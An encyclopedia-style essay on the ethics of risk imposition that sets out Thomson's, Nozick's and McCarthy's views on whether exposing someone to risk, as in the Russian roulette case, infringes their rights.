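# Whether exposing people to a risk of harm violates their rights

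## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of risk imposition is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with exposing other people to a chance of harm. Drivers, surgeons, airlines and chemical plants all do this, usually without hurting anyone. Much of the debate centers on one imaginary case. A man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger sleeps on and never learns what happened.

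Nearly everyone agrees that the shooter acted wrongly, but they disagree about whether he wronged the sleeper, that is, violated a right the sleeper held against him. A right against injury does not obviously explain how he could have, because the sleeper was not injured. The sleeper was not frightened either, and his life goes on exactly as it would have if the shooter had stayed at home. So either the sleeper also had a right not to be exposed to the risk, or the act was wrong without wronging him or anyone else.

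In *The Realm of Rights*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging someone, which everyday speech blurs. She calls an act wrong whenever the agent ought not to do it, but says that one person wrongs another only by violating one of the other's rights. She admits that this second definition is stricter than ordinary usage. Someone who privately and mistakenly believed that you killed Cock Robin might say later that he had wronged you, though Thomson can find no right of yours that his thought violated.

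### What a right adds to a wrong

The rights in question are moral rather than legal. Thomson has a right that her neighbours keep their garbage off the sidewalk in front of her house except on Wednesdays, but only because her town made a rule about it. She would have a right that they not break her nose even if no law prohibited it. A right against risk, if there is one, presumably doesn't depend on law either.

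Some wrongs have no particular victim. A man who smashes the last fossil of an extinct species for fun acts badly, and anyone may tell him so, but he has not wronged any one of us more than another. Someone whose nose he breaks can complain on her own behalf, and she can also waive that complaint in advance. For Thomson, part of having a right against someone is that he needs to seek a release from you beforehand. If the sleeper had agreed to the game the evening before, he would have much less to complain about, whatever his friends thought of the shooter.

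David McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) starts from facts like the following, which he takes as settled. People may impose some risks on others only with consent, and other risks without it. Sometimes a person who imposes a risk must compensate anyone harmed. Sometimes a third party may harm someone to stop him imposing a risk, and governments may punish people for imposing certain risks. McCarthy observes that consent, compensation, self-defence and punishment "are what rights are centrally about", so it would be surprising if rights had nothing to do with risk.

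Compensation fits the roulette case least well. The person who breaks someone's nose in Thomson's example ought, other things being equal, to pay for the repair, but the shooter has left no injury to repair. Rowe notes in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that tort law, which deals with private injuries, grants compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm. If exposure to a risk were a harm in its own right, many more acts would call for compensation.

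Defensive force fits much better. A housemate who came in while the cylinder was spinning could knock the shooter down, or use much greater force, and the shooter would have no grounds for complaint. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) lists this among the signs that the shooter infringed a right. No amount of pleasure, for the shooter or an audience, could justify the game. The state could also punish the shooter, perhaps severely, unless he had a strong reason or excuse.

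Smith is right to treat these signs as defeasible evidence. The housemate has to act before he knows where the bullet is, and he is trying to prevent a killing, so the sleeper's right not to be killed may be enough to justify stepping in. States also punish failed attempts and drunk driving, but they can do so to deter people, without supposing that anyone's right was at stake. These explanations do not account for the thought that the sleeper, if he heard the story years later, would have a grievance that his housemate would not.

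A good deal of recent work sets rights aside and asks only which risks people may impose. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University project description, gives a reason to ask about rights as well, which is that knowing whether an act is permissible doesn't tell us whether anyone has a right against it. An act may be permissible because no one has such a right, or it may be permissible even though someone does. The difference determines who may defend themselves and who can ask for compensation.

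### Infringing a right and violating it

An example from McCarthy shows how an act can be permissible even though someone has a right against it. A woman falls ill and will die without a small dose of a certain drug. Her neighbour has plenty of it but is away, so she goes in and takes what she needs. The drug is his and he has a right that she not take it, but it is still permissible for her to do so.

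Thomson distinguishes infringing a claim from violating it. A claim, in her sense, is a right one person holds against another that the other do or not do something, and this report uses "claim" and "right" interchangeably. Anyone who acts contrary to a claim infringes it, but he violates it only if he also ought not to have acted that way. The woman infringed her neighbour's claim but did not violate it. She would have violated it if he had needed the same dose to stay alive.

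There are two ways to resist the distinction, and McCarthy rejects both. One could say that the neighbour only ever had a right that others not take his drug *impermissibly*. That keeps rights absolute but makes them useless for working out what is permissible, since one must already know the answer to apply them. Or one could add an exception, so that he has a right that others not take the drug unless a life depends on it. But then the woman took nothing that he had a right to keep from her, and it becomes hard to explain why she should replace the drug or pay for it when he comes home, as she plainly should. Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that she owes him this because she infringed his right.

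Exposure to risk could work in the same way, always infringing a right but only sometimes violating it. Suppose an ambulance driver runs a red light with a dying patient in the back, a teenager runs it for a dare, and both put the pedestrians at the crossing in equal danger. If pedestrians have a claim against exposure to danger, both drivers infringe it, but only the teenager violates it. The observation that people may impose many kinds of risk on one another therefore shows that there is no right against risk only if nobody may ever infringe a right. McCarthy offers a rule for how much good it takes to justify an infringement, which weighs the good against the burden on the person who holds the right.

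### What counts as a risk

A pure risk imposition is an act that puts someone at risk but leads to no injury, fear or disruption. Few real cases are pure. A sleeper who hears about the game at breakfast may panic, change the locks or move out, and then the shooter has harmed him in an ordinary way. Philosophers set such effects aside to see whether anything objectionable remains. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek insists on the same restriction. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent writing, he holds that if risking has any moral significance, it must lie in the risk and not in the injury or distress that may follow.

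Risk here usually means a probability of harm, and a probability depends on what one knows. Once the cylinder had stopped, the bullet was not under the hammer, so a person with all the facts would have put the chance of a shot at zero. The shooter knew that one of the six chambers was loaded but not which one, so on his evidence the risk to the sleeper was 1 in 6. This is evidence-relative risk, the probability of harm given the evidence available to the agent, as opposed to what will in fact happen. Without some such notion, it is hard to say that the sleeper was ever at risk. Smith also favours an evidential reading of probability, though he warns that the figure can change with how much detail the description of the act includes.

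The choice matters in one of Thomson's examples. A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch causes a small lightning flash in the house next door, which misses the neighbour. Thomson thinks that if the coincidences were already in place when he touched the switch, he imposed a high risk on the neighbour. In her view, we hesitate to say he acted wrongly because we still want to find an agent at fault before we call his act wrong. Relative to his evidence, however, the risk was close to nothing. McCarthy's dissertation, *Morality and Risk* (1995), supports judging him relative to his evidence. It argues that whether an act is permissible can depend on what the agent believes, or on what it would be reasonable for the agent to believe. Only the evidence-relative reading helps a person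 who has to decide before the outcome is known, though Thomson's verdict has some merit as a description of how the man may feel afterwards, since he nearly hurt someone.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. In McCarthy's illustration, a 1 in 10 chance of a 10-unit harm has an expected harm of 1 unit (0.1 × 10). By this measure, it is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of a 100-unit harm or a certain 1-unit harm. When an act risks several different harms, its expected harm is the sum of the expected harms of each.

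Expected harm is a convenient measure, but it is contested. Thomson points out that people generally prefer a minor harm, such as a bruise, to a risk of a major one, such as death. The Stockholm project objects that the measure leaves out a person's own attitude to risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that any such calculation captures everything essential about risk, especially in ethics.

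### Constraints and thresholds

A deontological constraint is a moral prohibition on treating people in certain ways, even when doing so would produce more good. Deontology is the family of theories that accept such constraints. It opposes consequentialism, which in its simplest form requires people always to bring about the best outcome they can. Piers Rawling, in *Deontology*, gives a typical example in which an angry mob will kill many innocent people unless you calm it by killing one innocent person yourself. A consequentialist may tell you to do it, while a deontologist may tell you that you must not, even though other people will commit several such killings if you refuse. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, restrict the term "constraint" to prohibitions that do not come from special relationships, so a parent's duty to favour her own child does not count as one.

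Constraints and rights often go together, because the victim's right is one explanation of why the agent must not kill him. But a constraint can also exist without resting on the victim's right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes agent-centred theories, on which each person's first concern is to keep his own conduct free of moral taint, whoever the victim may be. On one such theory, the constraint covers only deaths that the agent intends, as an end or as a means, and good enough results may justify an act that merely risks a death. The constraint would then not apply to someone who plays Russian roulette on another person while hoping that the chamber is empty. Anyone who thinks that constraints should clearly forbid this act has a reason to look for a different theory.

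Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint gives way once enough is at stake. Its defenders hold that killing an innocent person is ordinarily forbidden, but may be permissible, or even required, when nothing else will prevent a calamity in which thousands would die. According to Rawling, absolutists take the reason not to kill to be infinitely strong, while threshold deontologists take it to be finite but stronger than the value of the one life would explain. The threshold is therefore well above the point where the good merely exceeds the bad, which distinguishes the view from consequentialism. The view itself does not specify whether the threshold is a hundred lives or ten thousand.

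### The three main answers

Thomson accepts only the Harm Thesis, that we have claims against others that they not cause us harm. She thinks the roulette is wrong because the shooter imposed a high risk without good reason, not because it infringed any claim of the sleeper's. McCarthy defends the Risk Thesis, that we have claims against others that they not impose any risk of harm on us, however small. The High-Risk Thesis limits such claims to risks above some level, and Smith defends a version that measures the level by something other than probability. Oberdiek and another legal philosopher, Claire Finkelstein, argue that exposure to a risk is itself a kind of harm. If they are right, the Harm Thesis might already give the sleeper a claim against the shooter.

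The choice between these answers also matters for industrial risks. Imagine a chemical plant that exposes each of 100,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million chance of a fatal illness over its working life. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 90% chance that the plant will close without having killed anybody. Suppose that it does. If people have a right only against harm, the firm infringed none of its neighbours' rights, though while the plant was running they could object that it might. If people have a right against every risk, the firm infringed 100,000 claims by opening the plant, and it needed either the neighbours' consent or a justification it could give them. If the right covers only some risks, whether the firm infringed it depends on whether it covers a chance of 1 in a million. A company that builds AI systems that may cause a catastrophe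 is in the same position with respect to everyone the catastrophe would affect.

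## Nozick's problem and Thomson's case against the right, 1974 to 1990

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Like John Locke in the seventeenth century, he starts from a state of nature, in which people have rights but no government. Most people hire private agencies to protect them, but a few prefer to catch and punish wrongdoers themselves, perhaps by unreliable methods such as consulting tea leaves to decide who is guilty. The agencies would like to stop such a person before he punishes someone innocent. Whether they may do so depends on whether people may prohibit an act that only might violate a right.

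### Why risk is a problem for natural rights

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around an area of moral space. Anyone who hits you or takes your property without your consent crosses the line. A believer in natural rights has a clear answer about acts that are certain to cross it. Reckless driving is harder to judge, because the driver may get home without touching anyone, and nobody knows in advance whether he will.

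Nozick asks how small the chance of violating a right must be before imposing that chance is no longer a violation. A single cutoff for every kind of harm seems crude, since a 1 in 100 chance of death is far worse than a 1 in 100 chance of a bruise. He therefore considers a cutoff for expected harm, where an act violates your rights if its expected harm to you reaches some fixed value. That value is hard to choose. One candidate is the harm done by the most trivial act that is certain to violate a right, but in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

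Suppose that losing a penny is a harm of one cent and death is a harm of $10 million. Then a 1 in a billion chance of death has the same expected harm as the theft of a penny, and imposing it would violate the victim's rights. Much ordinary driving would probably violate rights by this standard. The tradition also sets no minimum amount for theft, so the cutoff for risk could be even lower.

Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line. He suggested in a footnote that it may be a mistake to start from probabilities, because they vary continuously and any line other than 0 or 1 will look arbitrary. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, and might then forbid one act while allowing another with a higher expected harm. Nozick knew of no satisfactory theory like this, though several philosophers, including Smith, have since tried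 to supply one.

Risks also add up. A hundred activities may each be too safe to worry anyone but together put everyone in real danger. Banning them all would be excessive, and in a state of nature nobody has the authority to decide which may continue. Nozick points out that a mine or a railway may be as dangerous to a passer-by as a compulsory game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. A society might allow the mine and prohibit the game because only the mine is valuable enough, but it is hard to see how an individual's natural rights could depend on that judgement of social value.

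### Compensation and fear

Nozick describes three ways a society could treat a risky act. It could prohibit the act and punish it even when nobody gets hurt. It could allow the act provided the agent compensates anyone whose boundary he actually crosses. Or it could require him to pay everyone he exposed to the risk, whether or not harm followed. Nozick thinks the last policy makes sense if exposure is itself a kind of boundary crossing, perhaps because people know about the risk and are afraid. But working out and making all the payments would be enormously expensive.

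He also noticed that people could turn a scheme that pays only for deaths into something close to one that pays everyone exposed to the risk. Suppose the chemical plant, which exposes each of its neighbours to a 1 in a million chance of a fatal illness, must pay $10 million to the estate of anyone it kills. While still healthy, a neighbour could sell the right to that payment to a company that buys many such rights. The right is worth at most $10 (a millionth of $10 million), so each neighbour would get a few dollars for the exposure. This would not make up for the death of a neighbour who fell ill, but everyone might find the arrangement reasonable beforehand.

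The legal scholar Charles Fried had proposed more simply that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since everyone gains the same freedom. Nozick objects that a child who dies from one of these risks never gets a comparable benefit.

Nozick asks why a society should ever prohibit an act instead of simply making the agent pay compensation. Suppose a man says that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if the money would fully make up for a broken arm, you would spend the month afraid. If the law allowed assault on these terms, everyone would be apprehensive, and the many people who were never attacked would get no compensation for their fear. Most people would not feel the same way if the warning concerned their car. Nozick concludes that a society has reason to prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they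 would be compensated.

Another reason is fairness. If you would pay up to $500 to do something to me and I would accept $100, a rule that lets you do it without my agreement and pay me $100 afterwards gives you all of the $400 we would otherwise have bargained over.

The argument from fear does not show that the sleeper in the roulette case had a right against the shooter. The sleeper felt no fear. Other people might be afraid to live in a society that allowed such games, but that would be a reason to ban them for everyone's sake. Nozick also says in a footnote that an act must cross the boundary of someone's rights before the question of prohibiting it arises. So general fear could be a reason to prohibit a boundary crossing instead of allowing it with compensation, but it could not show that exposing someone to a risk crosses a boundary. Nozick also does not rely on fear in every case.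 He thinks that others may stop an independent who uses his tea leaves only once in ten years, even though this would frighten hardly anyone.

Prohibiting a risky act can also be unfair. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anybody, and a ban seriously disadvantages him in a society that depends on cars. According to Nozick's principle of compensation, people who ban a risky act for their own security must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, for instance by paying for taxis. Nozick does not want to compensate people who play Russian roulette, because the game is not a normal part of life. But he admits that it is hard to classify acts in a way that excludes them, since roulette can be described as just a more dangerous way of having fun.

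Rabinowitz (1978), in the MIT doctoral dissertation *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's solution for risky acts that are not aggressive "radically mistaken" and blamed the state-of-nature approach. Even if Nozick's principle is sound, it only determines who should pay when a society bans a risky act, not whether the act would have infringed anybody's rights.

### The stove

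Thomson started instead with an act that seemed entirely safe. In "Imposing Risks" (1986), she imagines that she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She judges that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove.

Both judgements sound right, but Michael Zimmerman argues in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) that they cannot both be true. Thomson caused the death by turning on the stove, and the way to avoid causing it was to leave the stove off. If she ought not to have caused the death, it is hard to see how turning the stove on could have been permissible. Zimmerman accepts that it was permissible and rejects the judgement that she ought not to have caused the death.

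By 1990 Thomson was treating a similar case in the opposite way. In *The Realm of Rights*, a man flips his hallway switch and a freak series of coincidences burns his neighbour. The case is the same as the one in which the flash misses, except that the neighbour is hurt. Thomson says the man ought not to have flipped the switch, although nobody could have known this and he was not at fault. That also avoids the conflict, but it means that people often do what they ought not to do with no way of knowing beforehand.

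Zimmerman's verdict is more useful to someone deciding whether to turn on the stove. Accepting it does not require giving up the neighbour's right, because an act can infringe a right and still be permissible. One could say that Thomson acted permissibly, given what she knew, but still infringed her neighbour's claim not to be killed. This would explain why she might owe the neighbour's family something, much as the woman who took the drug owed her neighbour a replacement.

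### The log on the highway

Thomson's argument about risk takes up only a few pages of *The Realm of Rights*. It begins from the Harm Thesis, which holds that people have a claim against being harmed by others. If a man throws a log into the highway and someone later trips over it and breaks an arm, the man has infringed that person's claim, even if he was not at fault.

In Thomson's next version of the story, a landowner clearing his land beside the highway does not care where the logs go, so he throws one into the road. A man who walks to work that way every morning sees it and does not trip. The landowner seems to have acted wrongly, but he has harmed no one, so the Harm Thesis cannot explain why.

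The Risk Thesis could explain why the landowner acted wrongly, because it gives people claims against exposure to risk as well as against harm. If the thesis is true and the log put the commuter at risk, the landowner infringed the commuter's claim without justification. Thomson says the thesis would be a boon to moral theory if true, because the same explanation would cover both harmful acts and acts that only might have done harm.

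### Is a disadvantage a harm?

Thomson next considers an argument for the Risk Thesis. On this argument, someone puts you at a disadvantage if he makes it probable that something bad will happen to you. People dislike being at a disadvantage, and generally prefer a certain bruise to a small chance of death. If putting you at a disadvantage is a way of harming you, then by the Harm Thesis it infringes a claim of yours. Since imposing a risk on you puts you at a disadvantage, the Risk Thesis would follow.

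Thomson rejects the idea that a disadvantage is a harm. In the roulette case, she sees no reason to think that the player harmed the man he aimed at. The risk of a major harm isn't itself a harm just because people prefer a minor harm to it.

Her reply seems right as far as it goes. Many people would sooner pay for fire insurance than spend a year without it, but if there is no fire, the person without insurance ends up no worse off. Preferring one prospect to another is a judgement about what may happen, not evidence that the worse prospect has already done damage. The argument is also weak because Thomson's definition, read strictly, covers only people who make a bad outcome probable, and a log in the road does not make it probable that anyone will break his neck. So even if every disadvantage were a harm, the argument would support a claim only against probable harms, not against all risks.

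Thomson's reply depends on what counts as a harm. She assumes that a harm leaves a person hurt or worse off, which Finkelstein and Oberdiek later disputed.

### The man in Hong Kong

Thomson also objects to the Risk Thesis itself, since she does not think that refuting one argument for it shows it to be false. She argues that it implies we infringe too many claims. The commuter passes the log every morning, and other people use the road now and then. One man was in Hong Kong when the landowner threw the log, but he might have changed his plans, flown in, walked along the highway and tripped. If imposing any risk, however small, infringes a claim, the landowner infringed claims held by this man and by everyone else in the universe who could have reached the log. Thomson says that we "might well prefer" a theory of rights that avoids this result.

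It is odd that a man could infringe billions of claims by throwing one log, without anyone noticing or suffering for it. The number of people who hold claims cannot be the problem, because on the Harm Thesis everyone, including the man in Hong Kong, already has a claim that the landowner not injure them.

One answer, which McCarthy develops, is that a tiny risk infringes a right so slightly that a tiny benefit can justify it. Suppose the commuter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an arm and the man in Hong Kong a 1 in 10 billion chance. Saving himself a minute's walk is a poor reason for the landowner to impose the larger risk, but it may be reason enough to impose the smaller one. He would then have violated the commuter's claim but only infringed the other man's. By Thomson's own definition, he would have wronged only the commuter, which is the conclusion most people would want.

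This largely answers the objection, because it shows that the Risk Thesis does not forbid people to do things merely because someone far away might be affected. But it does not remove the oddity Thomson pointed to, that the landowner infringed the man's claim at all. For Thomson, part of having a claim is that others need to seek a release from it beforehand. Nobody would seek a release from everyone in the universe before throwing a log, and if a risk is so small that no one needs to seek one, the claim against it doesn't seem to require much of anyone. Smith similarly finds it jarring that another person's rights could count for so little. The Hong Kong case shows that the Risk Thesis is extravagant, but not that it is false, and Thomson's mild wording suggests that she did not think she had refuted it.

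### How high is high?

The obvious fallback is the High-Risk Thesis, which limits our claims against being put at risk to cases where the risk is high. Thomson asks how high a risk must be, and whether the landowner imposed a high risk on the commuter but not on the people who use the road occasionally. A threshold would also have to depend on how bad the harm is, because a 1 in 10 chance of death is much worse than a 1 in 10 chance of a bruise.

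She then argues that in the log case there is nothing to measure against the threshold. If the commuter had tripped, he might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. So there is no single harm that the landowner risked, and therefore, she says, no such thing as the size of the risk. In Russian roulette, by contrast, the player risks one particular harm, death, with a probability fixed by the number of bullets and chambers.

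A risk can have a size even when many different harms are possible, because expected harm can be added across outcomes. Suppose that on some scale a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a broken arm as 50 and death as 10,000. Suppose also that the commuter has a 1 in 100 chance that his worst injury is a bruise, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is a broken arm, and a 1 in a million chance that it is death. His expected harm is then 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.07 units, which is a good measure of the total risk to him even though it does not correspond to any single injury. Roulette also involves many possible harms, since a bullet may graze, paralyse or kill, so it does not differ from the log in the way Thomson suggests.

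This calculation answers her objection only if bruises and deaths can be measured on a common scale and expected harm is what matters morally about a risk. Both assumptions are disputable. The calculation also leaves her other question unanswered, because measuring a risk doesn't determine where the threshold should go. Nozick's problem therefore remains, since any threshold will seem arbitrary, and someone exposed to a risk just below it will have no claim while someone exposed to one just above it will.

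### Wrong without infringing a claim

Having set both theses aside, Thomson argues that the roulette is wrong because the player imposes a high risk of harm on someone and nothing in the circumstances makes it permissible. She points out that an act is sometimes permissible because it gives people an advantage, meaning that it makes a good outcome probable for them, even if that outcome never comes about. An act can likewise be impermissible because it puts a person at a disadvantage, even if no harm follows. Neither judgement requires appealing to a claim.

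Thomson thinks that exposing people to a risk can be wrong, but not because it infringes a right of theirs. She does not claim that risks matter only when someone gets hurt, or that people may impose them freely. McCarthy tentatively reads her as holding that a theory of rights does not have to explain the ethics of risk at all, which would leave it to other parts of morality.

Thomson deals with the log differently. The commuter was unlikely to be harmed, so she doubts that the risk to him explains why the landowner acted wrongly. She thinks the crucial fact must be that dumping logs in the highway is illegal. The law presumably exists partly because the road would be much more dangerous if everyone were free to dump logs there, though traffic and appearance matter too. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, throwing a log there would not be wrong, even if the commuter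 chose to walk that way every day.

This example proves less than she suggests. When a town marks a stretch of road for dumping, walkers have warning and can avoid it, so a commuter who uses it anyway has taken on some of the risk himself. To isolate what the law contributes, one needs a case with no law and no warning. If a landowner in a place without highway rules left a log across a path that he knew his neighbour used in the dark, he would surely act wrongly. Thomson could reply that this risk is high, but then the size of the risk, not the law, explains the wrong.

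Her explanation of the roulette case also relies on the word "high", whose vagueness she had just held against the High-Risk Thesis. If it is unclear how high a risk must be to infringe a claim, it is equally unclear how high it must be to make an act wrong without justification. She has a partial defence, because whether an act is wrong can depend on a gradual weighing of reasons, which needs no sharp line, whereas a person seems either to have a claim or not to have one. But Thomson thinks that claims vary in strength. According to her Aggravation Principle, the worse you make things for someone by failing to do what he has a claim to, the more stringent his claim. She could similarly have said that we have claims against all risks, with weaker claims against smaller risks, and her only reason not to is the Hong Kong case.

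### What is lost if nobody in particular is wronged

Thomson's view makes it partly a matter of luck whether the shooter wrongs the sleeper. He infringes the sleeper's claim not to be harmed if the bullet is under the hammer, but he infringes no claim if it is one chamber along, even though his reasons and evidence are the same. This is consistent, because on her view a person's claims concern what others in fact do to him, and fault is a separate matter. But it means that a man who points a gun at a sleeper's head may infringe no claim, while the man who blamelessly burned his neighbour by turning on his own hall light did infringe one.

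Thomson's account can explain some features of the roulette case that seem at first to require a right against risk. For example, the sleeper's advance consent makes a difference that his housemate's would not. Thomson can say that by agreeing to the game, the sleeper waives his claim not to be killed if the gun goes off, and that his housemate cannot waive it for him. So the sleeper does have a right before the trigger is pulled, and the shooter risks infringing it.

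It is harder for Thomson to explain what the shooter owes the sleeper once everyone knows that the chamber was empty. The sleeper would be the obvious person for the shooter to apologise to, yet on Thomson's view the shooter did not wrong him, in her strict sense of violating one of his rights. She can allow that the shooter should feel terrible and has special reason to be ashamed in front of the man he nearly killed, but not that he failed to do something the sleeper was entitled to.

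The shooter's own horror would not settle the matter either. The English philosopher Bernard Williams had noticed that people feel acute regret for harm they caused without fault, a regret that bystanders do not share. Thomson does not accept that such feelings are a sign that the agent has infringed a claim, though she thinks that the man whose light switch sent a flash past his neighbour may reasonably shudder for years. She imagines that someone leaves a baby on her doorstep on a cold night while she is asleep, and it dies before she finds it. She would shudder for years over that too, though she infringed no claim of the baby's, since on her view nobody has a claim to be saved.

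Much therefore depends on how confident one is that the sleeper has been wronged. Smith thinks the sleeper would surely see the game as a violation of his rights and not merely as something the shooter ought not to have done. Thomson cannot easily dismiss such a judgement, because her method treats considered verdicts about cases as data and builds the theory around them. Richard Mooney, reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review* in 1992, complained that this method leaves little to engage a reader who does not share a verdict. Thomson accepts that someone who thinks her starting judgements false has as serious an objection as someone who finds a mistake in her reasoning. She could still reply that we can be sure only that the shooter acted wrongly, and that whether he also violated a right is a question for the theory.

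## McCarthy's defence of a right against every risk, 1997

Thomson's main objection to the Risk Thesis was that it implies that anyone who does something slightly dangerous infringes the claims of people all over the world. McCarthy accepts this implication but still defends the thesis. He starts with judgements that nearly everyone shares about permission, consent, self-defence, punishment and compensation, and asks which theory of rights best explains them, rather than deriving the right from the nature of persons or of freedom.

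To show what a theory of rights is for, McCarthy imagines two people who agree about what everyone may do in every possible situation. They could still disagree about which rights people have, because one list of rights might explain their shared judgements better than another. A good explanation would derive those judgements from a few principles and give plausible answers about new cases. If it fits most of our judgements but conflicts with a few, we could correct those few, since they may come from bias.

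This method makes the case of the man in Hong Kong less troubling. Thomson and McCarthy presumably agree about what the landowner may do to him. They disagree only about whether he has a claim, and for McCarthy that depends on which theory explains more. The method's weakness is that a rival who can explain the same judgements without the right has no reason to accept that the right exists.

### The trade-off rule

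McCarthy's explanation relies mainly on Thomson's view that whether someone may infringe a right depends on how much good the infringement would do and how much worse off it would make the right-holder. In McCarthy's rough version, an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The good must exceed the burden, probably by a wide margin. Perhaps at least one person must also gain more than the right-holder loses, and preventing harm may count for more than providing other benefits.

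When the infringement consists of exposing someone to a risk, McCarthy measures the burden by expected harm. He says a risk makes a person "prospectively worse off", whether or not the harm occurs. The scale from the log case, on which a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm and death as 10,000, illustrates this rule, though McCarthy's own examples do not include such calculations.

A man drives through the country for pleasure every Sunday morning, exposing Jones, who lives near the road, to a 1 in a million risk of death. The expected harm to Jones is 0.01 units, or a hundredth of a bruise. A pleasant morning is worth much more than that, so the man is permitted to drive.

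Suppose that racing through a town puts a pedestrian at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, an expected harm of 1 unit. Arriving a few minutes early for lunch does not sufficiently outweigh that, so the driver needs a better reason to speed. But if speeding to the hospital raises a critically injured passenger's chance of survival by 1 in 10, the expected good is 1,000 units, and he may speed.

Suppose an experimenter exposes someone to enough radiation to give her a 50% chance of dying, an expected harm of 5,000 units. McCarthy thinks that no amount of good would normally make such a heavy exposure permissible without her consent.

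The radiation case is harder to derive from the rule than the other two. If the required good rises in proportion to the burden, a large enough benefit would justify any exposure. McCarthy can say that the requirement rises faster than the burden and eventually becomes impossible to meet, but then there must be some level at which that happens. He criticises the High-Risk Thesis for needing a line between high and lower risks, so it is a little awkward that his own theory seems to need one at a higher level of risk. But crossing his line would change only how strong a justification must be, not whether the person has a right.

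He also allows that factors other than expected harm may matter. A game of Russian roulette with a bullet in one of a million chambers would put Jones at the same risk as the Sunday drive, yet many people would forbid it, so the rule may also have to depend on the agent's intentions.

### The pond and the river

McCarthy's most interesting argument against the High-Risk Thesis concerns a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. He could dispose of it safely, but that costs more than he would like. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each bear a 1 in a million risk. For the sake of argument, 1 in 100,000 counts as a high risk and 1 in a million does not.

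On the High-Risk Thesis, using the pond infringes Bloggs's right, and using the river infringes nobody's. But the expected number of deaths is only 0.00001 from the pond, compared with 1 from the river (a million people times 1 in a million). If the risks to different people are independent, the chance that at least one person dies from the river is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the risks are perfectly correlated, because the chemical is either harmless or deadly to everyone, there is a 1 in a million chance that all million people die, and the expected number of deaths is still 1.

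McCarthy's intuition is that if saving the money does not justify using the pond, it does not justify using the river either. He thinks the natural explanation is that the rights of the million people combine into a stronger constraint than any one of them alone. The High-Risk Thesis rules out this explanation, because it implies that using the river infringes no one's rights.

McCarthy adapted the case from one by the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who drew a different conclusion from it. In *Rights and Risk* (1986), McKerlie argued that a moral view based on rights cannot, by its basic nature, handle risk satisfactorily. In his version, which involved chemical waste and a group of farmers, the farmers could transfer their land to a single owner, whose rights would then forbid the disposal. McKerlie thought the disposal objectionable whether or not they did so. A view that tests an act against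 each individual's claims can miss a danger that is spread over many people.

Small burdens on many people are also a problem for McCarthy. Each person by the river bears a burden of 0.01 units, the same burden that the Sunday driver may impose on Jones for fun. If the polluter had to justify himself to each person separately, saving the cost of safe disposal would probably be a good enough reason every time. McCarthy reaches the right verdict only by adding up the million small burdens. He admits that aggregation is notoriously unclear in non-consequentialist theories, and does not treat the example as decisive. If burdens add up without restriction, his theory begins to resemble a comparison of total expected harm with total benefit, except that the benefit must be much larger than the harm.

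The example is weaker against Thomson, who does not accept the High-Risk Thesis. She can say that pouring the chemical into the river is wrong because it will probably kill someone, which would infringe that person's claim not to be harmed. A defender of the High-Risk Thesis could give the same explanation. But it would then be strange to insist that pouring the chemical into the pond, which is much safer, infringes a right when pouring it into the river does not unless someone is hurt.

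McKerlie mentions two related cases that raise the same problem for a threshold. In one, suggested to him by the American philosopher David Lewis, a person performs a series of acts that each fall below the threshold but together put one victim in serious danger. In the other, several people each perform one such act against the same victim. Forty years of Sunday drives can illustrate the first case. They amount to 2,080 drives and a total risk to Jones of about 1 in 480, about 200 times the level that the pond example treated as high. If the threshold is applied to each drive separately, none of them counts as an infringement. On McCarthy's view each drive infringes Jones's right slightly, so the infringements can be added up.

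### Consent and self-defence

Consent can make an infringement permissible when the trade-off rule does not. Medical researchers may expose a volunteer to radiation because she agreed to it, but not without her agreement, because the value of the experiment does not sufficiently outweigh the burden on her. McCarthy holds that consent works this way for rights in general, and that the Risk Thesis extends it to risk without any new principle.

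He adds that even someone who could rely on the trade-off rule ought, other things being equal, to ask the right-holder first. He thinks this duty lapses when asking would be unduly onerous. The woman who needed her neighbour's drug did not have to track him down on holiday. Drivers likewise need not ask everyone along their route, because people who impose risks often don't know whom they will endanger, or endanger too many people to ask them all.

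That covers the man in Hong Kong, but not quite Jones, who lives beside the road and would answer his door. Presumably the trouble of asking must be weighed against the size of the risk. If the expected harm to Jones from the drive is a hundredth of a bruise, even a short conversation about it may impose more on him than the drive does. This would not excuse a driver who planned to race past the house every night from asking.

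People may use force against some risky acts but not others. You may not forcibly stop your neighbour from turning on his gas stove, though it puts you at a slight risk. Nor may you use force against every wrong act; rudeness, for example, is wrong, but you may not hit someone for it. McCarthy proposes that force is permissible when it is necessary to stop someone from impermissibly infringing a right, provided it is not too great in relation to the risk. So a pedestrian may not use force against an ambulance driver who runs a red light to save a patient, but he may use some against a teenager who does it for a dare.

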